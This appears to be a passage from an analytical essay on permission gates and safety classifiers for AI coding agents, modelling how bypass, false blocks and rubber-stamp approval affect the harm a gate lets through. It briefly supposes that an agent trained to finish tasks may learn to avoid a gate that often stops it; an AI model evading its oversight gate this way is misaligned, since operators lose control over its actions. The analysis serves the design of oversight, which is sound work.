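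Casualty figures can't show why more people died. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But nearly two thirds of respondents thought false alarms were rare where they lived, and how common people thought false alarms were didn't predict whether they took shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result and note that much of the earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, found no "cry wolf" effect.

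Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found no cry-wolf effect. In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, a county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report doing so. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relieved and grateful, not angry. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, so the surveys mainly compared people who had experienced many false alarms with those who had experienced even more.

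Tornado warnings are also rare. The counties in those surveys had about 13 each in five years, while Anthropic writes that permission prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Drug interaction alerts, which appear on a doctor's screen during prescribing, are a closer comparison. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The rates have stayed high. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of one hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

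Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers clinics that had screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The clinics' higher acceptance rate suggests that removing needless alerts helps, but the clinics differed from the hospital in other ways.

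### How much bypass cancels a stricter gate?

A simple model shows when bypass matters. Suppose people do a share *b* of their work without the gate, and the gate has a miss rate *m*. All the harmful actions in the bypassed work go ahead, and so does a share *m* of the rest. The total share of harmful actions let through is

(1 − *b*)*m* + *b*.

| Gate | Miss rate | Work that bypasses the gate | Harm let through |
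|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| Milder | 17% | 5% | 21% |

The strict gate lets more harm through overall, although it misses far less of the harm in the actions it checks. The share of harm stopped is (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*). Switching from the milder gate to the strict one raises the share of harm caught among checked actions from 83% to 95%, a gain of about a seventh, but lowers the share of work checked from 95% to 75%, a loss of about a fifth. The two gates would stop the same share of harm if 17% of work bypassed the strict one instead of 25%.

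The same formula applies to AmPermBench, although nobody had switched anything off. Unchecked file edits made up 36% of the unauthorised actions, and the classifier missed 70% of the rest, so the overall miss rate was 81%.

The formula also gives a break-even point for Anthropic's two stages. The first stage alone has a miss rate of 6.6%, against 17% for both. If nobody bypassed the two-stage gate, the first stage alone would stop less harm once more than 11% of work bypassed it. The margin is much smaller if lost work counts too. In the example of 10,000 actions, work without a gate is worth zero on average, so with a false-block rate *f* the user earns

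9,900 × (1 − *b*)(1 − *m* − *f*).

By this measure, bypass of just 2.7% would cancel the strict stage's advantage.

In this model, a low threshold and an inflated estimate are equivalent ways to make the gate strict, since users see the same blocks. The comparison between gates depends on whether strictness causes the bypass. If a quarter of work would bypass any gate, the strict gate is better because it lets through 29% of the harm, compared with 38% for the milder one. Nobody has measured how *b* changes with a gate's false-block rate. The 25% in the table matches the share of Claude Code sessions that started without checks, but those users were avoiding prompts, not a strict classifier.

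Another assumption in the model is that bypassed work is as dangerous as the rest. If people mostly skip the gate for safe jobs, so that harmful actions are a third as common there, the strict gate lets through about 15% of the harm and the milder one about 18%, which reverses their ranking. If harmful actions are twice as common in the bypassed work, perhaps because the gate blocks risky jobs most often, the figures are 43% and 25%. An operator therefore needs to know what kind of work bypasses the gate, as well as how much.

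The formula counts all harms equally and holds the amount of work fixed. A strict gate might also stop some people from using the agent at all, which would lower both the harm and the benefit.

### Making bypass impossible

If *b* is zero whatever the gate does, the harm let through is *m*, and the strict gate is safer. An employer can bring *b* close to zero. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows company-wide settings that permit only modes in which the agent works inside a sandbox. Claude Code has a narrower protection. If the settings in somebody else's project would start a session with the checks off, the session starts with manual approval instead, although the user can still change the mode.

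Anthropic's classifier also has some rules that no request can override, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so they can bypass the gate, but only deliberately. People can also move the work to an agent without a gate.

Even when human approval is compulsory, people can in effect bypass it by approving everything, which is harder to notice. A tester who, after 50 prompts, refuses only 5% of planted dangerous commands misses 95% of them. With a classifier that stops 89% of the same commands, only 33% of the harm would get through even if a quarter of the work bypassed it. Making approval compulsory therefore does little good if people have stopped paying attention to what they approve.

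An agent trained to finish its tasks may also have an incentive to avoid a gate that often stops it, so an operator can't assume that only people will bypass the gate.

### Making a block cheaper

A false block does less damage if the work can continue. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false block then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

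Cheaper blocks also change the best threshold. In the cost rule, *B* is what the user loses when the gate blocks a harmless action. Suppose the agent recovers from four in five false blocks, at a cost of 0.1 each time, and the fifth still loses the full value of 1. The average loss is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28,

and with *L* = 99 the threshold falls from 1% to 0.28%. The operator can afford a stricter gate because its mistakes cost less, and users also have less reason to switch it off. This assumes that retries after a correct block don't lead to harm.

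Repeated blocks are a sign that either the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't or the gate is wrong about the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the session if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

How often such limits interrupt legitimate work depends heavily on the false-block rate. At 0.4%, an agent would accumulate 20 false blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions. At the 32% that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests, it would take about 63 actions, and if the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 44 actions. Users who gave ambiguous instructions would then be answering prompts again, and would be just as tempted to turn them off.

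Escalation also works only if the person pays attention. Testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than late, which is a reason to ask rarely, but even early on they refused only 17%. Changing what the person is asked may help more than asking less often. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so an operator could ask them to approve the intended result and its limits. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the gate would then make fewer errors of both kinds.

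The gate can also pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Suppose the weaker model delivers 60% of the value when the request is harmless and does a fifth of the damage when it is harmful. A refusal is worth zero. For a request with a 2% risk, the full model would lose about 1 on average, while the weaker model would gain about 0.2. At a 15% risk, even the weaker model would lose about 2.5 on average, so the gate should still refuse.

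The gain depends on the weaker model being less dangerous, which is plausible when the harm requires skill, such as finding a new way to break into a computer system. But a weaker model can delete the only copy of a database just as thoroughly as a stronger one.
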